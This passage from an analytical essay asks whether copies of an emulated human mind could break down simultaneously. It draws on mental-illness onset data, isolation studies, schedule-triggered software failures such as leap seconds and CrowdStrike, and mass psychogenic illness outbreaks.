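Copies of one mind could also break down on a schedule, without bad news to trigger it. The schedule might depend on a copy's subjective age or on how long it has been at work. An owner would want to know which, because a month's holiday might help a copy worn out by two years of bookkeeping but would not help one that was going to develop dementia at 59.

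### When mental illnesses begin

Solmi, Radua and colleagues (2021), in *Age at onset of mental disorders worldwide*, pooled 192 studies of the general population, covering 708,561 people with a mental disorder. For each disorder they estimated the ages by which a quarter, half and three-quarters of those people had fallen ill:

| Disorder | A quarter by | Half by | Three-quarters by |
|---|---|---|---|
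| Social anxiety | 9 | 13 | 17 |
| Obsessive-compulsive disorder | 14 | 19 | 29 |
| Schizophrenia | 21 | 25 | 35 |
| Depressive disorders | 21 | 30 | 44 |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder | 17 | 30 | 48 |
| Bipolar disorder | 22 | 33 | 49 |

Across all disorders, about 35% of those who fell ill had done so by age 14 and 63% by 25. *Integrated Mental Health Services for the Developmental Period (0 to 25 Years)* repeats an older, higher estimate that half of disorders start by 14 and three-quarters by 24. Most of the pooled studies relied on people's memories of when their illness began, so the ages are approximate.

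The serious illnesses all begin over a wide range of ages. The middle half of schizophrenia cases begin within a 14-year age range, and the middle half of bipolar cases within a 27-year range. By age 35, at least three-quarters of schizophrenia cases have begun, but only slightly more than half of bipolar cases. An owner worried about psychosis would therefore do better to scan a healthy 50-year-old than a healthy 20-year-old.

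These ages may partly reflect life events rather than a clock in the brain. Disorders caused by stress have peaks at about 15, 30 and 49, presumably in part because bad things tend to happen to people around those ages. Solmi and colleagues also found too few suitable studies to include dementia, the illness for which a set age is most plausible.

### How close together identical twins fall ill

The correlation of about 0.68 between identical twins' ages at onset of schizophrenia is an average from four studies. Their figures ranged from 0.57 to 0.86, according to *The genetic basis of onset age in schizophrenia*.

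A rough calculation turns this into years. If ages at onset followed a bell curve with the spread in the table, two unrelated patients would fall ill nearly 12 years apart on average. Identical twins who both fell ill would do so about six and a half years apart at the average correlation, or between four and eight years apart over the full range. (Real ages at onset have a long tail of late cases, so a bell curve is only an approximation.)

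If the template fixes everything behind the 0.68 correlation, the middle half of the copies that developed schizophrenia would fall ill within about eight subjective years of one another, instead of 14. That is too long to count as simultaneous at human speed, but copies running at 1,000 times human speed would live through those eight years in less than three days.

The correlation between twins' ages at onset may be too high. A family that has seen one twin fall ill will probably recognise the illness sooner in the other, which brings the recorded ages closer together. Researchers also miss pairs in which the second twin falls ill after the study ends, which are the pairs with the widest gaps. In a study of 717 patients from 327 Mexican and Central American families, the heritability of age at onset was only 0.33. But copies share more than twins do, so their onsets could be closer together.

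In a study of 788 pairs in the Danish twin register, identical twins fell ill closer together in time than fraternal twins, and the familial risk was 4.7 times higher when schizophrenia began before age 22 than when it began later. Copies of someone still well at 35 could develop only the late form, so the usual twin figures may overstate how many of them would fall ill together.

Some twins fall ill so many years apart that researchers could easily classify the later one as healthy. *Monozygotic twins with early-onset schizophrenia and late-onset bipolar disorder* describes a pair whom doctors assessed in their early thirties and again in their early fifties. One developed schizophrenia early. The other became manic much later, with hallucinations and delusions, and was diagnosed with bipolar disorder. Copies of one mind could presumably also break down decades apart and in different ways.

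*A Novel Model of Schizophrenia Age-of-Onset Data Challenges the Conventional Interpretations* treats this kind of delay as normal. It attributes schizophrenia to a series of mutations and calculates that the chance of both twins in a susceptible pair having the illness keeps rising throughout life, reaching about 80% at age 80. If so, many of the healthy co-twins in concordance studies would fall ill later, and most copies of a susceptible person would eventually fall ill, at widely scattered ages. But the 80% figure comes from a mathematical model, not from following twins to that age. If these mutations happen during life, an emulation that didn't model DNA wouldn't acquire any more of them.

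### Which of the body's clocks would run

Disorders would begin at these ages in an emulation only if its program modelled the processes behind the timing. Many disorders begin in the teens and early twenties, when puberty changes the body's hormones and the brain is still maturing. A template saved at 35 has already gone through both, so its copies would not repeat them.

If an emulation of a 15-year-old modelled the firing of neurons and the changes that store memories, but not growth, its copies could gain decades of experience while still having a teenager's brain. No human case is comparable. The copies might never reach the stage of maturation at which latent schizophrenia appears, or they might remain at a high-risk age indefinitely.

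Degenerative brain disease raises the same question later in life. In Alzheimer's disease, the most common cause of dementia, abnormal proteins build up for years before memory fails. A program that left out this chemistry would not reproduce the build-up, so a bookkeeper whose brain would have failed at 59 could reach that subjective age unharmed. But her template might already contain some damage. *The genetic basis of onset age in schizophrenia* reports that abnormal brain networks and a loss of grey matter may appear before the first symptoms of psychosis, so a person can seem well after the illness has begun. Whether the damage got worse in the copies would depend on whether the program modelled its cause.

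Designers who wanted a lifelike old age might program it explicitly, for instance by lowering the virtual body's hormone levels at set ages. All the copies would then go through the change at exactly the same subjective age, which even identical twins don't do. An owner who only wanted the copies to do bookkeeping would have little reason to pay for this, and could leave biological ageing out. The mental ageing Hanson describes would remain, since he thinks it comes from experience itself.

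### The third-quarter phenomenon

In the best-known claim about time served, Bechtel and Berning (1991, *The Third-Quarter Phenomenon*) proposed that when people are cut off together for a fixed period, their morale falls just after the midpoint and partly recovers towards the end. The idea came from anecdotes that Bechtel and a colleague had collected for a study of life in cold regions but left out of their report for lack of hard data. Chaplains, teachers, police officers and base commanders said that the hardest part of the winter was February, after the worst cold had passed. The chaplains thought marital counselling peaked then, the police remembered more accidents and assaults, and the commanders thought more people were absent.

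The slump is supposed to depend on the proportion of the stay that has passed, not on the number of days. According to the space magazine ROOM (2017), the early evidence for this came from a year in Antarctica, a short submarine mission and a 90-day simulation. Knowing that as much time remained as had already passed seemed to matter. Morale on a 100-day mission should therefore be lowest between days 50 and 75, and on a 520-day mission between days 260 and 390. If the bookkeeper reacted this way, her owner could start 10,000 copies on one morning and predict when they would all be at their worst.

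### Tests in Antarctica and in orbit

Most attempts to confirm the pattern have failed. *Time-dependent mood fluctuations in Antarctic personnel* (2017) combined 21 studies of 1,826 people. Negative mood did not peak in August or September, the third quarter of the deployment, and was worse at the start than at the end. Wilson (2011) had already suggested a looser version, in which a bad period often comes during the second half, usually in the third quarter but sometimes lasting longer. This version is harder to refute but much less useful for predicting a date.

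*Whither the Third Quarter Phenomenon?* (Kanas, Gushin and Yusupova, 2021) cites a count of 26 reports on emotions during spaceflights, polar stays and long simulations. Thirteen suggested no change in negative emotions over time, and the rest were split between increases and decreases. Kanas and his colleagues had also studied 30 astronauts and cosmonauts on missions of four to seven months to the Mir and International Space Stations, and found no significant differences in mood or social relations between quarters of the missions.

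Astronauts' private journals seem to support the original claim. Kanas and colleagues describe a study in which Stuster compared positive and negative entries by 20 astronauts. He judged from graphs that the balance worsened in the third quarter for 14 of them, but reported no statistical test. If each astronaut's balance had been equally likely to improve or worsen, 14 or more would have worsened by chance about 6% of the time. A slow decline over the whole mission would have produced the same count.

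On a long voyage, more than 70% of the Chinese sailors studied had symptoms of depression and anxiety that rose moderately in the first half and fell in the second. *Independent and joint trajectories of depression and anxiety symptoms* calls this pattern the third-quarter phenomenon, but the label doesn't fit very well because these sailors began to improve at about the point where the theory predicts a drop in morale.

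Some of the negative results could be due to infrequent testing. *Psychological monitoring in isolated, confined, and extreme environments* notes that monthly assessments in Antarctica can miss acute episodes that clear up before the next assessment. They would be much less likely to miss a slump lasting a whole quarter.

### Six men on a simulated trip to Mars

From June 2010 to November 2011, six men lived in a sealed facility in Moscow for 520 days, in a simulated flight to Mars known as Mars-500. They had delayed communications, limited food and a pretend landing at the midpoint. Basner, Dinges and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission*, gave them weekly questionnaires and recorded their movements with wrist monitors. The men's average scores over the whole mission, on scales from 0 to 100, were as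 follows:

| Man | Depression | Unhappiness | Stress | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | Split his sleep between the night and daytime naps |
| b | 0 | 9.8 | 0.3 | Drifted onto a day of about 25 hours |
| c | 0 | 20.9 | 21.5 | No disturbance |
| d | 0.4 | 2.6 | 1.1 | No disturbance |
| e | 12.1 | 49.8 | 31.1 | Reported symptoms of depression in 93% of weeks |
| f | 0.5 | 35.1 | 31.5 | Developed worsening insomnia and lapses of attention |

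The crew's average depression score rose from 1.4 in the second quarter to 3.1 in the third, which looks like the predicted third-quarter slump, but it was still 2.8 in the last quarter, and the rise came largely from one man (e). Basner and colleagues found no third-quarter effect on any of their measures.

Nobody broke down. Man e finished the mission, although his score reached the level of mild depression in seven of 74 weeks and moderate depression in one. The others may have felt worse than they admitted. In a test before the mission, man e showed the least tendency to present himself in a good light, and men a and f showed the most.

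The differences between the men tell us more about copies than the averages do. On a typical questionnaire measure, stable differences between crew members accounted for 55% of the variation, and most of these differences appeared early in the mission. A crew of copies of man d might have been cheerful for all 17 months, while a crew of copies of man e might have been miserable. An owner could probably tell the two men apart within a few weeks. Short tests would be less likely to reveal man f's insomnia, which worsened during the mission, or the increase in man e's symptoms in the second half.

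In *During the Long Way to Mars*, Wang, Jing and colleagues (2014) tested the same six men eight times and concluded that they had gone through something similar to the third-quarter phenomenon. The evidence is mixed. Total mood disturbance did not change significantly. Vigour did, but no two test days differed significantly. Blood levels of two signalling chemicals, serotonin and noradrenaline, rose around the time of the landing, which suggests a reaction to the landing itself.

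Wang was a member of the crew, and his account fits the theory better than the scores do. He describes a happy first two or three months, then a low period that lifted as the landing approached. After the landing, the men realised that almost half the mission remained. Most of them lost interest in talking and shut themselves in their cabins. This lasted four or five months, and they recovered when two or three months were left. But the landing was the most exciting event of the mission and came at the midpoint, so the slump afterwards could simply have been anticlimax.

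### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent missions haven't produced a clear slump either. University of Tsukuba researchers studied five people during SIRIUS-21, a 240-day isolation experiment in Moscow. The boundary between work and private life blurred in the second half, but performance did not decline.

A University of Zurich study found a steadier deterioration among 12 people at Concordia, a French and Italian station in Antarctica. They answered questionnaires four times over ten months and wore sensors that recorded when they were near one another. Conflict, isolation and suspicion grew over time, according to GB News' *Space missions could be left in peril* (2026). Ynetnews' *Isolation, tensions and division* adds that people who had more frequent contact with colleagues tended to report more conflict and mistrust.

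All four volunteers in the second of NASA's CHAPEA simulations of life on Mars completed the mission, leaving their windowless habitat in Houston on 31 October 2026 after 378 days. NASA's *CHAPEA Mission 2 Crew Reflects After 378 Days on Simulated Mars* quotes the crew's medical officer, Ellen Ellis, as saying that on most days she did not feel isolated, because she had three teammates to rely on. Her remark is no substitute for measurements, and the crew still had two weeks of evaluations ahead when Interaksyon's *Crew from NASA's simulated Mars mission emerges after 378 days in isolation* (2026) appeared. In Cologne, six people finished 100 days without sunlight on 1 August, according to DLR's *Day 100* (2026). That study, SOLIS100, should eventually help separate the effects of isolation from those of the Antarctic winter.

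### Strain, the end date and darkness

The slumps that some crews do report have at least three possible causes, and copies would behave differently under each.

Strain might accumulate, as it did with days in combat. *Biobehavioral and psychosocial stress changes during three 8–12 month spaceflight analog missions* describes a related hypothesis that compares a crew to a pot of water, which will boil over unless someone turns down the heat. The growing mistrust at Concordia fits this explanation. So does a comparison in *Human social isolation and stress*, a review of isolation studies, in which people who spent two to five summer months in Antarctica fared much better than those who stayed 10 to 12 months over the winter. But the summer visitors also had better weather and more chances to go outside.

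If strain causes breakdown, the timing depends on how many days a copy has worked, not on the length of its contract. Copies on a 100-day contract and copies on a 400-day contract would feel much the same on day 70. Copies started together would decline together, whatever their owner told them. Resetting a copy to the original template would remove all the accumulated strain, but resetting it to a state saved on day 60 would leave it with 60 days of strain.

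If the low point depends instead on knowing the end date, it would come later in longer contracts. Copies with a 100-day contract would be at their lowest around day 65, and copies with a 400-day contract around day 260. Copies that didn't know when their work would end would have no midpoint to dread, though uncertainty might upset them in other ways. The same review describes an experiment in which people who expected to spend 20 days in isolation reported more anxiety and stress than people who expected four. That suggests that expectations matter, though the longer stay could itself explain the result unless the researchers compared the groups after the same number of days.

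The effect of a reset would then depend on how much work the fresh copy believed lay ahead. If its owner told it that it was starting 100 days of work, the slump would come again around day 65. If the owner told it truthfully that the project had only 20 days left, the slump would come after about 13. Daily resets wouldn't necessarily help either, because the theory, taken literally, predicts a slump between the fourth and sixth hours of every eight-hour shift.

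Darkness could explain slumps at polar stations, because inland Antarctic bases have months without sun. Kanas and colleagues note that the third quarter there typically coincides with harsh winter weather, when people can't go outside for recreation. The Mars-500 crew had no seasons, and Basner and colleagues found no third-quarter effect in them. *Seasonal differences in depressive affect, worry-related sleep disturbance, and low energy* reports that even ordinary winters raise symptoms such as low mood and low energy among young people in Britain, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. But darkness doesn't explain Bechtel and Berning's original anecdotes well, since days in the northern hemisphere are getting longer by February.

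If darkness is the cause, copies in one virtual office would become gloomy in the same virtual winter, regardless of when they started or how long their contracts were. A reset would lift the gloom only briefly, because the fresh copy would wake up in the same winter. The owner could easily fix this because he controls the virtual sun. But if he tied the office's light to real daylight and ran the copies at 1,000 times human speed, one 12-hour night would last 500 subjective days, and every copy in the office would live through it at the same time.

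An owner could tell these explanations apart more easily than polar researchers can. He could start three groups of copies from one template in identical offices with a normal cycle of day and night. He would tell the first group that the work will last 100 days, tell the second that it will last 200, and give the third no end date. If all three groups declined at the same rate, the likely cause would be strain. If the first group reached its lowest point around day 65 and the second around day 130, the likely cause would be the end date. He could then repeat the experiment with a virtual winter.

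Bechtel and Berning warned that participants' expectations could distort such tests, as they may have done in the sensory isolation experiments. Copies would share the template's expectations, so if she had read about the third-quarter phenomenon before her scan, all of them might show it when they expected to.

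## Software that fails everywhere at the same moment

Unlike isolated crews, computers sometimes fail on a reliable schedule. Identical machines can work normally for years and then fail within the same second because they share a fault triggered by a particular date, a certain length of running time or a new instruction. An emulation would be a program running on such machines, so all its copies could share a fault of this kind even if the person they came from was healthy.

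### The leap second of 2012

The Earth's rotation is slightly irregular, so time measured by it drifts from time measured by atomic clocks. Since 1972, timekeepers have added 27 leap seconds to Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the standard behind civil time, to keep the two within a second of each other. They add each leap second just before midnight UTC, so it reaches every computer that follows UTC at the same instant.

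The leap second of 30 June 2012 disabled many servers running Linux. Stultz (2012), in *Potential fix for leapsecond caused futex issue (v2)*, a message to his fellow Linux developers, explained what had gone wrong:

1. Linux handled the extra second by setting its main clock back by one second.
2. It did not pass the change on to the code that runs timers, which kept its own record of the time. That record was now one second fast.
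3. Many timers therefore went off a second early. If a program asked to sleep for half a second, the timer ended the sleep immediately.
4. Many programs work in a loop: they check for something to do, sleep briefly and check again. Without the sleep, they checked continuously and overloaded the processor.

This state lasted until somebody set the clock, even if they set it to the time it already showed. Restarting an overloaded program would not have helped, because the fault was in the system it ran on.

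Some machines froze completely. Stultz could not reproduce the freeze at first, but in his later set of fixes, *3.0-stable* (2012), he treats it as a separate fault, a deadlock, in which parts of a program wait for one another forever. There seems to be no published count of the servers that failed. NDTV's *What Is Leap Second And Why Is It Being Phased Out?* reports that LinkedIn and Reddit crashed and that ticket booking failed at the airline Qantas.

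The timer fault had probably been in Linux since 2007, when developers removed the step that passed on clock changes. They removed it because it could cause a deadlock, and they expected the removal to make a timer late in one rare case at worst. Stultz's short test for the fault set a computer's clock to ten seconds before midnight, scheduled a leap second and checked what happened. Anyone who suspected a problem could have run such a test years earlier.

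### The leap second of 2017

The most recent leap second, at the end of 2016, broke part of Cloudflare's service, which handles traffic for many websites. The company's servers answer DNS queries, which look up the numerical address for a website's name. For some queries, the servers have to contact other machines, called resolvers, and they time the responses to favour the fastest.

In *How and why the leap second affected Cloudflare DNS*, Graham-Cumming traces the failure to a belief that time cannot go backwards. The program timed each lookup by subtracting its start time from its finish time. If a lookup took 0.005 seconds and the clock went back one second in the middle, the result was −0.995 seconds. The program smoothed its measurements, so the smoothed figure became negative only after a few bad ones. The program then passed that figure to a function that draws random numbers, which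 stops with an error if it receives a negative number.

At its peak, the fault affected about 0.2% of DNS queries to Cloudflare, and fewer than 1% of web requests returned an error. Only a small number of machines in the company's 102 data centres were affected. Engineers patched the worst-affected machines within 90 minutes and had fixed the problem by 06:45 UTC. Each data centre had several resolvers in case one failed, but this didn't help because the fault was in the code that chose between them.

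Cloudflare's failure came from a single fault and a single trigger, but most machines escaped it, probably because they were not timing enough lookups when the clock moved. Copies of the bookkeeper could likewise share a fault and reach midnight together, but be harmed only if they were doing a particular thing at the time.

Strowes, in *Reviewing the 2016 Leap Second*, explains that these faults survive testing because leap seconds trigger poorly tested code. That code hardly ever runs, so years of normal service provide almost no evidence that it works.

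### The plan to end leap seconds

On 15 October 2026, representatives of 69 countries voted to abolish the leap seconds that triggered these failures, according to Discover Magazine's *Timekeepers Ditch Leap Second Over Concerns of Digital Chaos*. From 20 May 2027, UTC will be allowed to differ from time based on the Earth's rotation by up to 3,600 seconds. International Business Times' *World's Timekeepers Vote to Scrap Leap Seconds* says that nobody is likely to need a "leap hour" to correct the difference for more than 1,000 years. The previous plan, CGPM's *Resolution 4*, gave governments until 2035 to raise the limit.

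One reason for hurrying was that the Earth's rotation has recently sped up, so timekeepers might have had to remove a second for the first time. BIPM's *Draft Resolutions of the General Conference on Weights and Measures* (2026) put the chance of this happening by 2035 at 30%. It described critical infrastructure as mostly unprepared, and estimated that preparing it would cost industry about as much as the millennium bug did.

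An owner of emulations could do the same thing more easily by running every copy on a private clock that never jumps. This would prevent failures caused by leap seconds, but not those caused by other shared dates that nobody had thought of.

### Counters that run out

Other faults depend on how long a machine has been running. A computer usually stores a count in a fixed number of binary digits. When the count exceeds the largest number those digits can hold, it overflows, often becoming negative.

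A software fault could have cut off the power in a Boeing 787, according to the Federal Register (2015). Each of the aircraft's generator control units contains a counter that overflows after 248 days of continuous power, which puts the unit into failsafe mode. Four main units manage the generators on the engines. If a crew had switched on all four at the same time, they would have shut down together, and the aircraft would have lost all its alternating current, even in flight.

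The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which issued the warning, did not give the counter's size, but the arithmetic makes it fairly easy to guess. A common type of counter holds numbers up to just under 2³¹. If it counts hundredths of a second, it overflows after:

- 2³¹ = 2,147,483,648 hundredths of a second
- = about 21,474,836 seconds
- = about 248.55 days, or 248 days and 13 hours

Boeing reported that the fault had come up in laboratory testing, but by then the aircraft were already in service. Finding it just by leaving the units on would have taken more than eight months of continuous running. The FAA ordered airlines to switch the power off at least every 120 days. An airline that missed one shutdown would still reach only 240 days, too few to trigger the fault. The order covered 28 American aircraft. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018)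 later required new software in all six control units on each aircraft, and by then 55 American aircraft needed it.

Some storage drives had a similar fault with worse consequences. The server maker Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE, 2019) warned customers that certain drives would fail after 32,768 hours of operation, about three years and nine months, and that neither the drives nor their data could be recovered. It added that drives put into service together "will likely fail nearly simultaneously". Since 32,768 is 2¹⁵, The Register's *Gospel according to HPE* (2019) suggested that this was another overflowing counter, but HPE did not confirm this.

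Companies often protect data by spreading it over several drives, with enough extra information to rebuild the contents of any one that fails. DV Hardware gives the example of RAID 5, a common arrangement that survives the loss of one drive but not two. This works well if drives fail separately, because someone can replace the first before the second fails, but not if all the drives have the same fault and were installed on the same afternoon.

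HPE later announced a separate fault in other drives at 40,000 hours and has described another at 70,000. Neither number is a power of two, so a simple overflow explains them less well.

### Subjective time and machine time

A counter in an emulation might measure either subjective time or the time its computer had been on, and the choice could greatly affect when it overflowed. Suppose the program that runs the bookkeeper's copies counts hundredths of a subjective second and overflows at 2³¹. Copies started together at 1,000 times human speed would all reach the limit in just under six hours. A scout run ahead of the rest would reach it first and warn the owner. Resetting the copies every evening would prevent the overflow if the reset also restored the counter to its old value.

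If the counter measured the computer's running time instead, a fast scout would give no warning, because its computer would reach 248 days at the same time as any other switched on with it, however much time the scout had experienced. Resetting the copies wouldn't help either, unless the owner also restarted the computers. The owner would need to switch on one computer a month before the others, or restart them on different days.

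### The CrowdStrike update

In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update, which crashed millions of Windows devices, according to The Hacker News (2024). Starting the machines on different days would not have helped.

CrowdStrike's sensor, a program that watches for attacks, regularly receives files describing new threats. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) explains that the sensor could handle 20 input fields but the update of 19 July supplied 21. When the sensor tried to read the extra field, it read past the end of the relevant memory and crashed the whole computer.

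The mismatch had existed for months. CrowdStrike introduced the feature in February, and Cybersecurity Help's *CrowdStrike publishes final root cause analysis of Falcon Sensor outages* reports that earlier updates worked normally because none of them required the sensor to examine the 21st field. Their success therefore didn't show what would happen when an update required the sensor to examine that field.

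A company's spare Windows computers would also have failed if they ran the same sensor and received the same file. Linux and macOS computers were unaffected because they did not use that file, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that it took ten days for about 99% of the Windows sensors to come back online.

According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), each update must now pass through successive groups of machines before general release, and customers have more control over when they receive it. Cloudflare's engineers also released their fix in stages, even during their emergency, trying it on one machine and then on one data centre before applying it everywhere.

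An owner could release changes to the emulation program or the virtual office to one group of copies at a time. This would catch faults that appear soon after an update, but probably not those triggered by a date or a counter, which might not appear until long after the last group had received the faulty code.

### What these faults would do to a mind

In the mildest case, an emulation program with such a fault would stop. Every copy of the bookkeeper would freeze at once, but if the owner had recent saved states, he could repair the program and restart the copies. To them, the time outside would seem to have jumped forward. The outage would be serious, but it wouldn't damage their minds.

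Corruption would be worse. Suppose the program models a brief signal at a synapse that fades by a factor of e, about 2.7, every tenth of a second. The program uses the elapsed time to calculate how much of the signal remains. If a careless programmer had tied this calculation to the computer's clock and the clock went back by one second, the program would multiply the signal by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, instead of shrinking it. If this happened at synapses throughout the brain, it might resemble a massive seizure and could permanently change the connections that store memories.

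All the copies might then become mentally ill in the same second. A sensible designer would avoid this mistake by measuring time in simulated steps. If it happened anyway, the owner's best remedy would be to restore the copies from states saved before midnight.

It is much harder to see how a mind could fail this way by itself. No known process in the brain counts to an exact number and then stops. The biological timing of mental illness varies so much that identical twins who both develop schizophrenia often do so years apart. Brains also tolerate small errors that would stop many programs. The closest human equivalent to the CrowdStrike file may be the flashing light that triggers seizures in some people with epilepsy. It could affect every copy of such a person in the same room, but most seizures end within minutes and cause no lasting loss of function.

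The software cases are therefore much better evidence that the program could fail for every copy at once than that every copy's mind could fall ill at once. Running half of the copies on a second, independently written program could protect that half from the first kind of failure, provided that its programmers hadn't made the same mistake. It wouldn't protect against a weakness in the bookkeeper herself, since both programs would be running her.

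If many copies did collapse together, the timing would help to identify the cause. Collapses in the same second, or after exactly 248 days and 13 hours of running, would suggest a fault in the program, while collapses spread over several subjective weeks would suggest a problem in the emulated mind.

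## Whether breakdown would spread from copy to copy

A breakdown could also begin in one copy and spread to others because they saw it or heard about it. Symptoms spread between people this way in mass psychogenic illness, formerly called mass hysteria. In *Mass Psychogenic Illness*, the epidemiologist Timothy Jones (2000) writes that people who share a belief about what is wrong with them have symptoms that suggest a physical disease, but doctors can identify no cause and find little clinical evidence of disease. He adds that the condition affects normal, healthy people and that their symptoms are real.

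No single test identifies it, so investigators rule out poisons and infections and look for typical features. The symptoms tend to follow a trigger such as a strange smell, come on quickly, fit no one disease and clear up once the patients are apart. They spread by line of sight. People fall ill after watching others do so, while others who had the same supposed exposure stay well. All these features have exceptions, according to Jones.

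*The Rise of Functional Tic-Like Behaviors* (Martindale and Mink, 2022) distinguishes two forms. In the anxious form, people feel dizzy, sick or short of breath after a sudden fright, and usually recover within a day. In the motor form, they twitch, lose strength or have trouble walking, and the symptoms develop and fade over weeks or months. Only the motor form comes close to breakdown in the sense of a lasting loss of function.

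### The school in Tennessee

On 12 November 1998, a teacher at a high school in McMinnville, Tennessee, noticed a smell like gasoline and soon had a headache, nausea and dizziness. Several students in her room then felt ill too. The school sounded the fire alarm, and the other students watched as ambulances took her and some of her class away. *Mass Psychogenic Illness Attributed to Toxic Exposure at a High School* (Jones, Craig and colleagues, 2000) reports that 100 people went to the emergency room that day. The hospital kept 38 of them overnight and sent them home in the morning. Inspectors found nothing wrong, and the school reopened on the 16th. The next day several students felt so ill that the school called ambulances again, and another 71 people went to hospital.

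Twelve government agencies joined the investigation. They took over 220 air samples, surveyed the area from the air and explored nearby caves, but found no poison that could have caused the illness. The patients had fallen ill in 36 classrooms served by several separate air systems, and they used more than 30 different words to describe the smell.

A month later, the investigators gave a questionnaire to 284 students, of whom 71 had been ill. The shares who had fallen ill were as follows:

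| | Ill if yes | Ill if no |
|---|---|---|
| Saw another ill person | 40% | 16% |
| Knew that a classmate was ill | 46% | 13% |
| Noticed an unusual smell | 49% | 14% |
| Female | 33% | 14% |

Students' locations before the alarm made no difference to whether they fell ill, which counts against gas as the cause. But the table probably exaggerates the effect of seeing or knowing a patient. Students who had been ill had more reason to remember a smell or a sick classmate, and those who went to hospital would have seen other patients after falling ill.

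### Le Roy and the German YouTuber

Students at a high school in Le Roy, New York, began to twitch, jerk their heads and make sounds they couldn't control. Martindale and Mink count 18 girls and one boy between August 2011 and January 2012. SciTechDaily puts the earliest cases in May and says that eight students had symptoms by the end of October. *N.Y. Mystery Illness* (Kindelan, Davis and Moisse, 2012) reported nearly two dozen cases in the town by February, including a 36-year-old. The state health department classed the outbreak as mass psychogenic illness, according to *A systematic review to characterize functional tic-like behaviors* (Gary, Shaw and McGuire, 2026).

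From about 2019, similar symptoms appeared in people who had never met. That February, a 23-year-old German named Jan Zimmermann started a YouTube channel about his tics, which gained a million subscribers in under three months. Doctors at a Tourette clinic in Hanover then began to see patients who moved and shouted as he did. *Mass social media-induced illness presenting with Tourette-like behavior* (Fremer, Szejko and colleagues, 2022) describes 32 of these patients, aged 11 to 53. The symptoms had started abruptly in 27 of them. Most of the words they shouted were common obscenities, but seven patients also shouted the German for "French fries", one of Zimmermann's phrases.

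These doctors selected patients who had seen such videos, so they couldn't show what share of viewers fell ill. Gary and colleagues cite a survey of 9,253 people in Germany, in which 0.17% had the condition by a strict definition and 0.36% by a broad one.

Most of the patients interviewed at follow-up had improved. Hartung, Schmitt and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Term Follow-Up of Patients with Mass Social Media-Induced Illness*, interviewed 30 of the clinic's 53 patients, or their mothers, about 26 months after their first assessment. Seven had recovered completely, 16 were much better, three were slightly better, four were unchanged and none were worse. The other 23 patients did not take part and may have fared differently. Results elsewhere were more mixed. In the studies that Gary and colleagues review, about three-quarters of 56 adolescents in Boston improved, but about a fifth of 43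 in London got worse, and many of the London patients also developed other neurological symptoms without a neurological disease.

The symptoms spread widely and usually faded, but some patients remained ill for years. If copies reacted as these people did, many might fall ill within days or months, but far fewer would suffer a lasting breakdown.

### What makes symptoms spread

Seeing a case in person may matter more than seeing one on a screen. *Rapid onset of functional tic-like behaviors among adolescent girls* (Firestone, Holzbauer and colleagues, 2023) describes eight girls at a rural school in Minnesota who developed tics within five weeks of one another in 2021. All eight could name other girls with symptoms, but only three had watched videos of tics beforehand. Firestone and colleagues concluded that the girls had mostly picked up the tics from one another. But the school had only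 about 60 students in each year, so girls without tics could probably have named the same people. The Tennessee investigators had a stronger case because they also questioned students who had stayed well.

People may also be more susceptible when they identify with the sufferer. Gary and colleagues describe an international registry of these patients in which 87% were female, but at the Hanover clinic, where the model was Zimmermann, a young man, half were male. This evidence is indirect, and young men may simply have watched Zimmermann more. If identification does matter, copies of the bookkeeper would be unusually susceptible, since nobody could be more like them than another copy.

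Stress before the outbreak was common among patients. All the Minnesota girls had signs or a history of anxiety or depression, and Fremer and colleagues found a recent stressful event, such as a family conflict or a change of school, in 22 of their 32 patients. Neither group of researchers compared the patients with healthy people who had seen the same tics. A study in Calgary included healthy people and found much more depression and panic disorder among the patients. But the patients were no more suggestible than the healthy people. They had also seen no more tic videos, which counts against the idea that the videos were the main cause.

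Media and official attention may also help an outbreak spread. Jones and colleagues think that intense media coverage probably heightened anxiety in McMinnville and may have contributed to the second wave. In Le Roy, the school district stopped commenting on students' health after medical experts warned that continued coverage could harm the patients, The Batavian reported. The evidence that attention makes outbreaks worse is weak, because large outbreaks attract more ambulances and reporters either way. Wessely (2000), in *Responding to Mass Psychogenic Illness*, leaves open whether sending in teams of specialists reassures people or convinces them that something is seriously wrong. An owner who suspended all work to examine every copy would risk alarming the copies in the same way.

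### Objections to the diagnosis

Patients and their families often think doctors diagnose mass psychogenic illness too soon. In Le Roy, some blamed a chemical spill from more than 40 years earlier. In McMinnville, three senior health officials had independently suggested that diagnosis before the full investigation began, so a parent could reasonably have wondered how open-minded the investigators would be. The investigators also found that several floor drains in the teacher's classroom had dried out and no longer kept sewer gas out. A real smell may well have started the outbreak, even if it can't explain the illness in 36 classrooms.

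Jones and colleagues admit that proving no poison escaped detection is very difficult, if not impossible. In a separate article, Jones argues that outbreaks of sudden illness with so little physical evidence have rarely turned out to have a toxic cause that investigators missed at first. This is reassuring but somewhat circular, because officials usually stop looking once they call an outbreak psychogenic, so a poison they had missed would not be counted. He also warns that the person who starts an outbreak may have a different illness from those who fall ill later, and that any large group of patients may include some with an unrelated disease.

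The label itself can do harm. Wessely argues that people who hear their illness is "all in the mind" may stay ill partly to prove it was real. But 11 of the 30 patients whom Hartung and colleagues followed up thought that learning the correct diagnosis had helped them.

An owner of copies would have another reason to misuse the diagnosis. If a program fault made 500 bookkeepers confused, blaming hysteria would be cheaper than repairing the program and compensating their clients. But the owner could check far more thoroughly than the investigators in Tennessee could. He could run a copy's saved state again on a better program, without any news of the other patients. If the copy developed the same confusion, contagion would not be needed to explain it.

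### The difficulty of proving contagion

Contagion is hard to prove even when the illness is undisputed. In 2011, Rosenquist, Fowler and Christakis used records from the Framingham Heart Study, which has followed residents of a Massachusetts town for decades, and found that depressive symptoms clustered among friends, and even among friends of friends' friends. One friend may have made another depressed. But something else may have affected both, such as a factory closure, or they may have been alike before they met, since people prone to depression may seek out each other's company.

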